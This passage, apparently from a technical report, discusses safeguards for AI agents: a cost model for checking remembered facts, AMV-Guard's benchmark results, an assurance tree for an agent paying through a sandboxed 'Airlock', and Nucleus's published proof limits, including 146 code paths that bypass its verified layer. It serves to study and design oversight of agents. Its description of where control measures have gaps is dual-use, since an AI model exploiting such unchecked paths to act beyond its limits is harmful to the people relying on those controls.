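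In their simplest model, a remembered fact is wrong with probability p, and acting on a wrong fact costs θ. Declining to act costs κ. A check costs c and gives the right answer with probability r. Suppose the address is wrong with a probability of 10%, declining costs 10 euros, and a check costs 1 euro and is right 90% of the time. The average costs, in euros, are

act at once: 0.1 × θ
decline: 10
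check, then act only if the check confirms the address: 2.8 + 0.01 × θ

The 2.8 is 1 euro for the check plus 1.8 euros for the 18% chance of a negative answer, which leads the agent to decline at a cost of 10 euros. The last term covers the 1% of cases in which the address is wrong but the check confirms it.

The best choice therefore depends on what a mistake would cost. Below about 31 euros, the agent should ship without checking. Between 31 and 720 euros, it should check first. Above 720 euros, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address would leave too much risk. A confirmed address still has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so shipping a 2,000-euro parcel to one would lose an average of 24 euros, compared with 10 for declining. A check that is always right would remove the 720-euro limit, as long as it cost less than 9 euros.

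A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues built this principle into AMV-Guard, a program that works out which facts a proposed action depends on, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and picks the most useful check. After each check, it decides whether to act, check something else or decline.

The test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, with the simulated world changed so that many of the agent's memories were wrong. The fixed policy in the table had the same information but didn't adjust its choice of checks as answers came in.

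| Policy | Harmful actions that ran | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an action ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything possible | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Fixed choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

The policy of checking everything still let harmful actions through because it didn't limit the risk that remained after the checks. AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than the fixed policy. The zeros exclude mistakes in the agent's plan or its understanding of the request, and with those included, 7.0% of runs with AMV-Guard caused some harm.

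The results were weaker on AppWorld, a second benchmark, where the researchers transferred only the part that decides whether to check. Checks cost 21% less than with the fixed policy, but the agent still took a harmful action in 7.9% of cases. It completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% under the fixed policy and 35.5% with no checks.

Wang and colleagues say their simulator guarantees that a run will replay in the same way, but not that the program has listed every fact an action depends on, that its error probabilities are right, or that real checks behave like the simulated ones. Facts missing from the list go unchecked. When they tested the program with unfamiliar tools, data formats or wording, harmful actions ran in 8% to 15% of cases. They warn against treating a low rate of harmful actions in the simulator as a general guarantee of safety.

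The reliability of a check also depends on where it gets its answer. If the orders database wrongly lists a kettle as returned, the shop's agent will get the same wrong status when it queries the database again, however reliable the database usually is. Asking someone to look on the shelf takes more work, but it could reveal the mistake.

### An assurance tree for one payment

Some conditions will remain that nobody can remove or check at a reasonable cost. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties to a contract record them in an assurance tree. The claim they want to rely on is at the top, the conditions that support it are below, and each of those can rest on further conditions. The parties mark how they deal with each one:

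- **Proved** means that a mathematical argument establishes it from stated premises.
- **Assigned** means that a named party undertakes to keep it true.
- **Mitigated** means that tests, monitoring or independent checks reduce the risk.
- **Accepted** means that the parties know about the risk and go ahead anyway.

A condition can have more than one mark. The table shows such a tree filled in for the family's first hotel night, which the agent pays for with a virtual card limited to 927 euros. The claim at the top is that the family's card charges stay within its 2,000-euro budget. The marks are examples of what a family and an agency might agree on.

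| Condition | Mark | Who answers for it | Support, or what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment program records 927 euros before it requests the card | Proved | Its developer | A proof about the code, which assumes that storage works |
| Nothing else changes the record | Assigned | The Airlock's operator | A review of who has access |
| The agent has no other way to pay | Assigned | The Airlock's operator | A test of the sandbox |
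| The provider accepts instructions only from the Airlock | Assigned | The payment provider | Written terms, and a test with the wrong password |
| The provider declines charges above 927 euros | Assigned and mitigated | The payment provider | A test charge, and a daily comparison with the card statement |
| If every charge is within its recorded limit, the total is within 2,000 euros | Proved | Both parties, at signing | Arithmetic |
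| The budget covers every cost the family cares about | Accepted | The family | The hotel may collect a city tax in cash |

Only two of the seven conditions have a proof. The provider's promise to decline larger charges is probably the condition most worth testing, since the amount the family can lose depends directly on it. The tree also shows which contracts need review if the provider changes its terms.

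Naming a party responsible for a condition settles who should supply evidence and who pays if the condition fails, but it doesn't make the condition true. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could include an automatic remedy, such as a refund from reserved funds when a card statement shows an excessive charge, but they have not developed or tested such remedies. The refund would depend on the statement being right, so the remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool. It also can't respond to a failure that leaves no trace in the records.

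### Published limits and their effects

The developers of Nucleus, a program that controls what AI agents may do, already publish part of this information. Their *Verified Claims* lists nine properties that they have checked by machine, each with a note headed "What it does NOT prove". For example, one proof shows that when an agent combines secret and public data, the result is labeled secret. According to the note below it, a secret without the right label gets no protection. Another note assigns labeling to whoever installs the software.

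The page also lists known gaps. At 146 places in the code, the program reads files, runs commands or contacts websites without going through the verified layer. The developers also proved that two different code repositories or branches can end up with the same identifier, because "a/b" and "a-b" both become "a-b". They therefore tell users not to base permissions on that identifier alone.

These notes are easier to write than an assurance tree, and they describe existing software. They include less about what happens when a condition fails, since they don't name anyone who would pay for the damage. Automated tests reject any code change that breaks a proof, but they can't check the labels, which each company assigns to its own data.

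It is less clear whether disclosure leads to better outcomes. The clearest evidence comes from Waghmare and Sufi, whose list of tools includes how to undo each action. According to one entry, a certain command fully reverses a commit, which is a saved change in the version-control program Git. Because the claim was explicit, they could test it, and they found that the command loses information if the user was in the middle of merging two versions. Disclosure therefore helped them find a false assumption, but they didn't measure whether this prevented harm to users. Nucleus provides no figures on how its notes have affected the people who install it.

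Disclosure might also backfire. Zhu and Wang warn that a record of successful checks may make a reviewer more confident even when the facts behind it are wrong. They recommend showing clearly what remains uncertain, and judging such displays by how often people approve unsafe actions rather than by how much they trust the system. In a fairly simple experiment, two groups of reviewers could decide on the same payments, some based on false records, with only one group seeing the list of unverified conditions. If that group approved just as many of the bad payments as the other, the list wouldn't be protecting customers, though it would still be useful to engineers and auditors.
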